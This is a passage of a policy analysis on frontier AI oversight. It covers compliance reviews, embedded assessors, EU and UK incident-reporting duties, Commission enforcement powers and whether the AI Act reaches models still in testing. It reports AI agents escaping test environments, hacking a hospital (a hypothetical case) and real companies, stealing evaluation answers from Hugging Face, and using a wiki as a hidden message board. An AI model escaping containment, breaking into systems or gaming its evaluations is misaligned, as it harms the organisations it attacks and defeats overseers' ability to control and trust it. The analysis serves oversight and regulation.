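Companies worry, with good reason, that deeper access makes theft and leaks more likely. A stolen copy of the weights would let a rival or a criminal use the model without safeguards. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work through secure connections or on the company's premises, under contracts like those used in other industries. But a small non-profit may have much weaker security than a large developer. The deepest access should go to a few well-protected evaluators, even though this will make it harder for new evaluators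 to enter the field.

### Compliance reviews and embedded assessors

Most evaluations test a model, but many of a developer's promises concern its own conduct. Larkspur might promise to test its model every three months, delay a release if the model reaches tier 2, and keep the weights on protected servers. Even a well-designed virology test cannot show whether Larkspur kept any of these promises. The Code requires signatories to assess whether they have followed their own frameworks, but lets them carry out the assessment themselves.

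*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by GovAI researchers Aidan Homewood, Sophie Williams and colleagues, examines another approach, in which an independent reviewer checks whether a company has followed its safety framework. The paper covers practical choices, including who should do the review, what evidence they should see and how much they should publish, and sets out versions from minimal to comprehensive. In a minimal review, Larkspur might show selected documents to an accounting firm. In a more ambitious one, specialists could interview its engineers and publish their main findings.

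Homewood and colleagues expected such reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but also to cost money and create security risks. A review also takes the framework as given, so Larkspur could pass on every point even if its framework permits too much risk. The reviewer may also miss changes made after the review ends, which matters when a company trains several versions of a model in a year.

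An embedded assessor stays longer and works inside the company, with access much like an employee's. GovAI researchers had proposed a similar, bank-style form of supervision for government, but companies adopted a private version in 2026.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR staff employee-like access, and compared them with the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

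The first results from such access came in November, when METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A tester without that data could not have made this estimate by questioning the models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers speed up. Anthropic's reason may be sound, but readers cannot check an important part of METR's argument.

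The comparison with bank examiners also has limits. Examiners work for the state and a bank cannot end their visit, whereas METR and the other assessors depend on contracts that developers may decline to renew. Long stays can also make assessors sympathetic to the developer's staff. American bank regulators try to limit this by rotating the lead examiners at large banks, and AI developers' assessors could do the same.

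Governments could build on these agreements without hiring hundreds of inspectors. A law could require the largest developers to admit an assessor from an approved list, let the regulator choose which one, and give the regulator the unredacted report. Larkspur would still pay the assessor, but could not pick a lenient one or dismiss a strict one. The AI Office can already demand internal documents from a developer that sells a model in the EU, so it could ask for the evidence behind a redaction, while AISI would need the developer's consent to see it.

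## Reporting serious incidents: from proposals to duties

Some faults escape testing and appear only when people use a model, or when a test goes wrong. Officials can learn of these faults through incident reports. A prompt report gives them time to warn others whom the same fault could harm. Reports of near misses, in which something almost caused grave harm, let them act before anyone gets hurt. After a few years, legislators would also be able to see from the records which harms happen and which rules need changing.

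Advisers often cite aviation as a model. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descending towards Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but had no system for warning other airlines. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential scheme through which American pilots can report such errors.

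### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposal

In June 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed incident reporting for AI in the UK. Shaffer Shane noted in *AI incident reporting* that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents since 2014. The figure covers all kinds of AI, and many of the incidents predate any model that governments would now call frontier AI.

The main problem identified in the proposal was that nobody in government kept track of all serious AI incidents. British regulators would collect some reports in their own fields, but would probably miss new kinds of harm from frontier models. DSIT might learn from the news that an agent had acted against its instructions, that someone had used a model to work on a biological weapon, or that an AI companion had given a vulnerable person dangerous advice. The government could also overlook its own mistakes,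 such as an AI system wrongly stopping someone's benefits.

Shaffer Shane recommended starting with public bodies, which would report failures in their own use of AI to a central government body, perhaps by extending the standard form on which they already describe their algorithms. Meanwhile, DSIT would ask regulators and other experts where the worst gaps were and train staff to investigate incidents. It might also set up a pilot database, which could eventually hold reports from all UK regulators.

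None of these immediate steps placed a duty on developers. The plan could therefore be carried out quickly and easily, since ministers can tell departments what to report without passing a law. But a government department, such as a benefits office, is unlikely to discover that a model has tried to escape from a developer's test environment.

Digital Watch's *CLTR urges UK government to create formal system for managing AI misuse* compared the proposed hub to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which investigates crashes to prevent more of them and does not assign blame. In Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank*, Ekaterina Almasque of the venture capital firm OpenOcean said the idea made sense because investors want certainty and stability.

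The Centre returned to the subject in September 2025 with a report on whether the UK was ready for AI security incidents. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises the Centre's warning that major incidents, such as disruption to critical infrastructure, were becoming more likely as AI grew more powerful and more common. The government took up both reporting and emergency response in October 2026, but by then it had abolished DSIT, which was supposed to run the 2024 scheme.

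### What counts as a serious incident in EU law

Under Article 3 of the AI Act, an incident involving an AI system, including a malfunction, is serious if it causes one of these harms "directly or indirectly":

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
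- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" makes the definition broad, since a model may be only one link in the chain of events. But every item on the list requires harm to have already happened, so the definition excludes near misses.

Article 55 also requires developers to track and document serious incidents. Their reports must cover possible corrective measures and go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance that this duty is separate from Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report to national authorities. Suppose another company builds a tool on Larkspur's model that decides which emergency patients doctors see first, and a patient dies after the tool makes a mistake. Once the high-risk rules apply, that company would report under Article 73 and Larkspur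 under Article 55.

The Code of Practice turns the Act's "without undue delay" into deadlines of two, five, ten and 15 days. The two-, ten- and 15-day limits match those in Article 73. The Code adds the five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and cases in which someone steals a model's weights or the model copies them out itself. It is unclear whether a signatory must report a breach that causes none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident, though a cautious company would. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting among the questions the Code leaves open.

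### An AI agent in a hospital network

Suppose Larkspur has signed the Code and is selling its model in the EU. On Monday 4 October 2027 its engineers in Toronto are testing an AI agent that runs on the model. The agent finds a weakness in the test environment and reaches the open internet. On Tuesday it breaks into the network of a hospital in Lyon and overwrites part of the system that schedules operations. The hospital cancels surgery for two days and sends ambulances elsewhere. On Sunday 10 October a Larkspur engineer reads about the disruption and finds the hospital's address in the agent's logs.

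Under the Code, the time limit starts when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved, in this case on 10 October. Samwald and colleagues also require a report when the developer only suspects, "with reasonable likelihood", that the model caused the harm.

| Type of harm | Time limit for the first report | Larkspur's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 12 October |
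| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 15 October |
| Death | 10 days | 20 October |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 25 October |

Developers have more time to report a death than a network break-in. A likely reason is that an attack can spread while the authorities wait, and the cause of a death can take longer to establish.

Larkspur can be sure that the five-day limit applies, because its agent broke into a hospital. The two-day limit is harder to interpret. The disruption was serious, but perhaps not irreversible if the hospital restores everything from backups. Permanent loss of patients' records would probably make it irreversible. Larkspur may not know by Tuesday whether the records can be restored, so it would be sensible to report by then. If it later learns that a patient died in a diverted ambulance, it can add this to the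 report.

Larkspur's first report must give the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events and the model involved. It must also describe the available evidence of the model's role, what Larkspur has done or plans to do in response, and anything it recommends that the authorities do. Larkspur might write that the agent was active in the hospital's network from 5 to 7 October, that Larkspur has shut the agent down and kept the logs, and that other hospitals with the same software should install an update. If Larkspur doesn't yet know something, it can leave that out and say so.

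Larkspur can leave the root cause to a later report, where it will have to explain which of the model's outputs led to the break-in, what inputs produced them and which safeguards failed. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the company has to send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If Larkspur files its first report on 12 October and resolves the incident on 26 November, it owes an update by 9 November and the final report by 25 January 2028.

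Because the time limit depends on what the developer knows, a company with poor monitoring gets longer to report. Larkspur took five days to connect its agent with the hospital and could have taken months. The Code tries to prevent this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research and incident databases, and to make it easy for customers and others to report problems. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, who wants companies to monitor what agents do as they run. Baker's employer sells security software, but the point is sound, because an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal took months to come to light.

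#### If the hospital is in Leeds

Neither the Act's definition nor Article 55 requires the harm to occur in the EU. Under Article 73, by contrast, reports go to the authorities of the member state where the incident happened. Most naturally read, the Act requires Larkspur to tell the AI Office about an incident at a hospital in Leeds too, because the same model is on sale in Paris and could cause the same harm there. Larkspur's lawyers might reply that the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market. The AI Office could settle this with brief guidance. Even if the AI Office received a report, Article 55 would not oblige Larkspur to send one to the UK authorities.

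#### If the agent fails to get in

If the hospital's firewall stops the agent, Larkspur doesn't have to file an incident report, because nobody has been harmed and there has been no serious breach. It still has to review its safety framework early if the near miss suggests that the model's risks are unacceptable. If a related incident occurs later, Larkspur's reports on it must include any connected pattern the company has found, such as data on near misses. The AI Office might therefore not hear about the escape until a second agent had succeeded, which is the mistake that American aviation made in 1974.

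### The UK's plan and the cyber bill

British ministers announced their own plans on 12 October 2026, after a summer in which agents escaped from tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the government would consider how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses through the regime in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The National Cyber Security Centre and AISI would also work out how to respond to a major incident with AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread further than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

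The bill updates British rules on the cyber security of essential services. It was already well advanced, so ministers could use it without waiting for a frontier AI bill. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), organisations covered by the bill would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a qualifying incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. Both would go to the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre. Digital service providers, managed IT service providers and data centres would then have to warn customers who were probably harmed by the incident.

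These deadlines are much shorter than the Code's. The bill would also cover some near misses, because organisations would have to report a significant breach of their systems even if it had not immediately disrupted their services.

But the duty falls mainly on those who run the services, and they may not know that AI was involved. If Larkspur's agent broke into the hospital in Leeds, the hospital could report a stolen password and some damaged files within 24 hours. Only Larkspur would have the logs showing that an AI agent had done it.

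On 19 October the UK government tabled an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help the government find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from happening again. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. Until ministers write those rules, the amendment may change little for developers.

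Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described a much broader power, which would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require developers to test their models and impose sanctions on those that refused. The law could cover a developer as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model. That would be a surprising power for a government whose Business Secretary has since rejected compulsory independent testing before release. It might also not cover the Leeds case, because the hospital had not bought anything from Larkspur.

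Smith's complaint about scrutiny is fair, because the government introduced the clause so late that Parliament had little time to examine it. The argument that regulation will delay new models is weaker. Smith cites GovAI research that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK, and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. But the UK had no frontier AI law at the time, so the British delays must have had other causes, such as data protection rules or companies' own priorities. The gap between the two figures could still reflect the EU's stricter rules.

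Other critics wanted the bill to do more. *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reported that the House of Lords National Resilience Committee had called for wider cyber regulation and better-resourced regulators. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords were due to examine the Commons' amendments on 7 December. In a report on 18 November, a Commons committee made its own recommendation on AI incident reporting.

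### Who should report, and how much

A good system needs reports from both the hospital, which sees the harm, and the developer, which has the logs. Companies object that they often cannot tell whether their model caused an incident. For example, if a criminal used Larkspur's model for part of an attack, the same attack might have succeeded without it. The Code therefore accepts reports based on reasonable suspicion and leaves the root cause to be established later. Waiting for proof would also make it harder to find. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the relevant evidence is scattered and that companies can easily lose or overwrite it, so they need to record it before they know anything serious has happened.

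Developers also fear that a report will help someone sue or fine them. The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm compares this with European data protection law, under which a company that reports a data breach does not automatically face a penalty, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. The US aviation regulator goes further and generally waives penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days, as long as there was no crime or accident. A similar promise for AI near misses would encourage developers to report them. It should not cover incidents that hurt people, or companies could escape punishment for negligence by reporting it.

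A duty to report near misses could produce far more reports than the AI Office's small staff can read, because agents often try things that their safeguards block. Regulators could define a near miss narrowly, for instance as a case in which an agent leaves its test environment or enters an outsider's system without permission. The Code already lets signatories combine similar incidents in one report, and regulators could accept near misses on a short monthly form. Lee Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, drew on other sectors' systems to recommend a mixture of compulsory, voluntary and public reporting. A sensible version for frontier AI would require reports of serious harm and of narrowly defined near misses, and invite reports of anything else.

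Deciding how much of a report to share is harder. A detailed account of how Larkspur's agent escaped could help someone attack another company, and would reveal how Larkspur builds its tests. The AI Act requires officials to protect confidential information, and the UK government wants to restrict international sharing under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the US and Canada. But if regulators keep everything to themselves, other developers cannot fix the same weakness. NASA removes identifying details from pilots' reports and publishes many of them. The AI Office could do something similar once a company has repaired the fault, although with so few frontier developers, readers might guess which one it was.

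A company may also decide not to report an incident, leaving the authorities dependent on its staff. For example, an engineer might find the hospital's address in the logs, and a manager might say the evidence is too weak to report. The AI Office has had a channel for anonymous tips since November 2025, so the engineer could contact it from Toronto. Anonymity may be the engineer's best protection, since the EU's whistleblower directive probably does not extend to Canada. In the UK, whistleblowers are usually safest if they go to a body on an official list, but no British regulator is responsible for frontier models. If ministers use the cyber bill to create a reporting duty for developers, they could name a body to receive staff reports in the same regulations.

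## The first use of EU enforcement powers, August to December 2026

Incident reports can alert the European Commission to a problem, but until 2 August 2026 it could do little if a developer ignored its questions. Developers had already had duties under the AI Act for a year, as Tech Policy Press noted, but the Commission gained the power to investigate them, order changes and impose fines only on that date. A few days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

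### From a request to a fine

The table lists the Commission's powers from mildest to most severe.

| Power | Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 91 | Demand the documents that the Act requires, and anything else it needs to check compliance |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to test it, with access that can extend to source code |
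| Order to reduce risk | 93 | Require the developer to make the model safer |
| Restriction or recall | 93 | Limit the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it |
| Fine | 101 | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Suppose the Commission sends a request to Larkspur, the invented Toronto developer. The Commission has to state the request's legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn Larkspur about fines for incorrect answers. If Larkspur doesn't reply, the Commission can send another request and then fine the company, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It can also fine Larkspur for giving incomplete or misleading answers or refusing access to a model, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Larkspur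 could therefore owe millions for a misleading answer about a model even if the model was safe.

The AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It must consult the AI Board of member states first. Detailed rules on how developers must provide access and how the Commission selects experts took effect on 10 August 2026, and Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces them. These experts must be independent, which could be awkward for an organisation like GovAI, which also advises developers.

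Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. It can enforce the general duties on documentation under the same article without an evaluation, but the article does not mention the safety duties in Article 55. If Larkspur's test environment is too weak, the AI Office will probably have to evaluate the model before it can order Larkspur to improve the environment. The evaluation could take months because the office has a small staff.

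Larkspur can defend itself at several points. Before an order, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue", in which Larkspur can offer its own remedies, such as cutting its hacking tests off from the internet. The Commission can make those commitments binding and close the matter. Otherwise, Larkspur has the right to comment before the Commission imposes a measure, and normally gets at least ten working days. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send Larkspur its preliminary findings. Larkspur can answer them in writing and see the Commission's file, except for confidential material. If fined, it can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

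### The incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment. According to The Next Web, they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's live systems to steal the answers to the evaluation they were taking. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. According to Euronext, Commission officials told reporters that both developers had informed them privately before the incidents became public. This contradicts MEP Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Benifei may not have known about the private briefings, which would be a reason for the Commission to tell Parliament sooner.

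More cases came to light in September. OpenAI confirmed on the 5th that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. Cornelißen cites The Next Web's report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, and notes that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, would not say when the Commission received the incident report. The date matters because developers must report serious incidents without undue delay. On 11 September researchers described a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

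Regnier told journalists the same day that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Regnier said the Commission could demand that developers reduce risks and, in extreme cases, recall their models. The threat to recall models was new, but it would be of limited use against this kind of incident, because an unreleased model that escaped from Larkspur's laboratory in Toronto would not be on the EU market.

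### What the AI Office asked, and whom

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who was close to the process because his firm represents model developers in the EU. Other accounts give 29 August or 1 September, but both dates are too late, because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv in an interview published on Wednesday 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

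Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. Regnier described two kinds of request, one on the safety and security of the most advanced models and the other mainly on copyright and transparency. Euractiv gives the figure of more than 30 for the copyright requests, which went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The safety questions went to a smaller group of companies, but the Commission did not say how many. This fits Mätzler's account that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

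Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions covered four subjects:

- how developers protect their models, both online and physically, so that neither people nor AI can steal them
- how much access they give to external evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

In a speech to the Scientific Panel on 9 October, Virkkunen added that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Most of these subjects match commitments in the Code of Practice, so a company that had followed the Code carefully should have had many of the answers ready. The advice that went into the Code therefore helped shape the regulator's first questions, even those to companies that had refused to sign it.

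OpenAI and Anthropic may not have been among the first recipients. Virkkunen said the safety request had not gone to every developer because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them. Regnier said the requests had gone mainly to companies without such informal contact. A formal request adds least when a company is already answering questions, which could explain why the Commission would leave out these two, even though their incidents are the best known.

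By October the Commission had gone beyond informal questions and sent binding requests. Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received them, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The AI Office had judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

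In November Uuk summarised further questions from the Commission to both companies. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. According to the Commission, the Scientific Panel had discussed the same problem at a special meeting on 9 October, along with loss of control and AI systems that improve themselves.

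European bodies have also tested models, but apparently without using Article 92. Before the powers began, Pisonero Hernández, a reporter for Agence Europe, wrote that Anthropic had offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. By September ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Testing open-weight models requires no legal powers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that in October ENISA and the Joint Research Centre confirmed tests of Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones.

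In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Such requests are the mildest of the enforcement powers the Commission gained in August, and the only ones it had publicly used by then.

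In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and two other non-profits, CeSIA and Pour Demain, called for the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend largely on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for enough staff and expertise to check claims about compute and test results. Staff and expertise are the more urgent need, because a fine based on a developer's own incomplete account would be easy to challenge in court. The AI Office also needs to know what happened before it can decide which remedy would work.

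### Does the Act cover a model that is still in the laboratory?

Virkkunen said on 9 October that the EU's existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). Several lawyers disagree. The AI Act mainly regulates products on the EU market, and the agents broke into Hugging Face and the three other companies during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape.

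#### The case against

The developers' best argument is Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 3 defines placing on the market as first supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a business. The same article's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before that point. On a plain reading, a new model that Larkspur is still testing in Toronto is not yet a general-purpose AI model in the legal sense, so Larkspur would owe no duties for it under Article 55, however dangerous it was.

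This exclusion also has practical reasons. Developers run thousands of experiments that never become products, and a legal duty to document each one would be a heavy burden. Legislators also want companies to test their models hard. If an agent's escape during a demanding test could lead to a fine, Larkspur might choose an easier test and learn less about its model. Laws on hacking and negligence could still apply if such an escape caused harm.

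#### The case in favour

The Commission can reply by citing Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce the systemic risks that arise from a model's "development" as well as those from its release and use. The word "development" would add little if the duties began only at release. The Act's preamble supports this reading, since it calls for evaluations before a model first goes on the market and for measures throughout the model's "lifecycle". The duty to notify the Commission can also arise before a developer finishes training a model.

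Lawyers for a developer could accept all this and still argue that the duties apply only to models the company eventually sells in the EU. Under that reading, Larkspur would have to assess its model before release, but an escape in the meantime would not breach the Act. A company that kept its most powerful model to itself would never owe these duties for it. Legislators probably did not intend this, but they may not have considered it in 2023, when companies usually released their best models fairly quickly.

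The Commission's July 2025 guidelines help its case in the common situation where a company is testing a retrained version of a model it already sells. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with the main pre-training run, and any later development by the same company, before or after release, is part of the same model. If Larkspur already sells a model in Paris and is testing a retrained version, that version belongs to a model that is on the market, and the exclusion for testing before release would be much weaker.

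This could matter for OpenAI, because The Next Web described one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face as the company's flagship, Sol. If OpenAI was already selling a version of Sol in the EU in July, the Commission could argue that the Act applied. According to Cornelißen, the Commission has declined to say which model versions are available in the EU. Guidelines give only the Commission's reading of the law, and the Court of Justice may read it differently.

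The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. This exception fits the break-in at Hugging Face poorly, because OpenAI did not intend its agents to reach the company. It would be easier to apply to a developer that deliberately released its agents onto the live internet.

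The Code goes further than the Act's plain wording. Signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to continue developing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, and to manage those risks before and after release. This makes it harder for them to argue that they did not expect duties during development. But a voluntary code cannot widen the scope of a law, and the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act.

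#### Use inside the company

Internal deployment raises a separate problem because the company is using the model in its everyday work, not just testing it. Suppose Larkspur finishes its tests and decides not to release the model, but its engineers use it to write software. According to recital 97 in the Act's preamble, the duties should not apply when a developer uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", so both a developer and the Commission can cite it in a dispute over whether the duties apply.

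The guidelines count a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The table applies these texts to Larkspur.

| What Larkspur does with the model | Do the duties in Article 55 apply? |
|---|---|
| Sells it in Paris | Yes |
| Tests a retrained version of a model it already sells in Paris | Probably, if the courts accept the guidelines |
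| Keeps it unreleased, but relies on it to run a service for EU customers | Probably, for the same reason |
| Uses it only to help build its successor | Disputed, since Larkspur can call this development |
| Tests an entirely new model | Disputed, and the exclusion for testing is strongest here |

The law is therefore least clear about what may be the riskiest use of a model, helping to build its successor. A model used this way may have access to the developer's code, chips and security systems, and any mistake it makes could carry over into later models.

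#### Conduct before August

Even if the Act covers the incidents, they took place before the Commission had the power to impose fines. The duties in Article 55 had applied since August 2025, so the Commission can argue that the companies were already breaking the law. The companies can answer that EU law forbids heavier penalties than those in force at the time of an offence. The AI Office had also promised companies that signed the Code a grace period until 2 August 2026.

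The Commission would have a stronger case if it looked at what the companies did after the incidents. Once Larkspur sells a model in the EU, it must be able to show that it assessed the risks properly. If one of its agents escaped from a test in July, and it released a related model in September without explaining how it had dealt with the cause, the AI Office could treat the September model's risk assessment as inadequate. It would not need to decide whether the escape itself was illegal. Stanciuc reports a bolder theory from people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Acting on that theory would bring the dispute over Article 2(8) straight to court.

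### What advisers had said about internal deployment

Advisers had warned about this gap before the summer of 2026. Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 that rules should apply before a model is released. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that tests just before release come too late, because by then someone could have stolen the model or misused it inside the company, or the model could have acted on its own.

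Charlotte Stix, Matteo Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, made more detailed proposals in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). They wanted safety frameworks to cover internal use and to limit who could use a model and for what. They also proposed oversight bodies inside companies and information sharing with governments. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) later examined the arguments for and against applying the Act to internal use, months before the Commission had a case. Peter Wills's proposal for bank-style supervision of developers would also cover internal use.

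The Code's drafters adopted only some of these proposals, and signatories still do not have to submit a full report on a model until around its release. None of the proposals changed the exclusion in Article 2(8), which only legislators can change.

An amendment could be narrow. It could require any company that sells general-purpose models in the EU to securely contain any such model it trains above the compute threshold and report escapes, whether or not it plans to release the model. Ordinary experiments would remain exempt, and developers could still run hard tests if they ran them safely. This version would leave out foreign developers that sell nothing in the EU, because enforcement against them would be difficult.

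An amendment would take a year or more, while the Commission could update its guidelines within months. It could explain when a tested version counts as part of a model already on sale, and whether using a model to build its successor counts as development. If the Commission opens proceedings instead, OpenAI and Anthropic may offer commitments to improve their test environments, and it may accept them. Such commitments would probably make the public safer sooner than a court case would, but they would leave other developers, including those in China, without a ruling on whether Article 55 applies inside their laboratories.

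## The House of Commons committee report of November 2026

*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, is Parliament's most detailed statement of what a UK law on frontier AI should contain. It was written by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which scrutinises the department run by the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds. Seven of the committee's 11 members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing Labour Party.

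The committee argues for safety rules partly on economic grounds. It uses OECD estimates to calculate that AI could add up to £38 billion to the UK's output each year. That figure assumes an extra 1.3 percentage points of productivity growth a year, the top of the OECD's range. The bottom of the range, 0.4 points, would give about £12 billion. The committee says Britain will get these benefits only if people trust AI, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust.

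Blair McDougall, a minister whose brief included small businesses, had given this argument some support in July. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), he said that firms' use of AI was often widespread but shallow, and that people were unsure how far to go with it. But rules for frontier developers address only part of the problem of trust. Rules on how a developer contains its test agents will not reassure a shopkeeper who doubts that a chatbot can fill in a tax return.

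### The evidence behind the report

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists the three panels the committee heard on 13 October. The first had four researchers: Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress; Aengus Lynch; Steven Adler of Guidelight AI Standards; and Geoffrey Irving of Resolution. The second had policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The third had Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, and senior officials from the Cabinet Office and the business department.

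Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, told MPs that the industry's tolerance of risk was "catastrophically high" (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). He also said that he had felt pressure to soften his public statements and that the company had stopped the publication of some internal research and forecasts. Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, described resistance inside the company to calling its technology dangerous, but accepted that the culture may have changed since he left in late 2024.

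The companies' witnesses knew Westminster well. Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith, a member of the House of Lords who had been Rishi Sunak's chief of staff when the government founded AISI. Google DeepMind's Owen Larter had contributed to the Tony Blair Institute's 2024 paper on a UK bill while working for Microsoft. A month before the hearing, Chi Onwurah, the chair of another Commons committee, had raised a related concern. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked why Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, could take a lobbying role at Anthropic and still chair ARIA, a public research funder.

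MPs agreed the report on 10 November, only four weeks after the hearing. They had planned narrower calls for written evidence on particular questions instead of a single, immediate call (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). This let them publish while the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still before Parliament. But it gave think tanks little time to prepare submissions, and anyone not invited to the hearing had less chance to contribute than in a normal inquiry.

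### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The first gap is that UK law does not define the harms that developers must avoid or the level of risk that society will accept. The committee says the government must make these decisions, as it answers to Parliament and can draw on advice from researchers. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, largely lets developers choose their own thresholds.

Much else in the report depends on this recommendation. Suppose a regulator wants to stop Larkspur, the invented Toronto developer, from selling a model that could help a science graduate make a known virus. Larkspur will ask how much help is too much. If ministers have not answered that question, the regulator has to defend its own answer in court.

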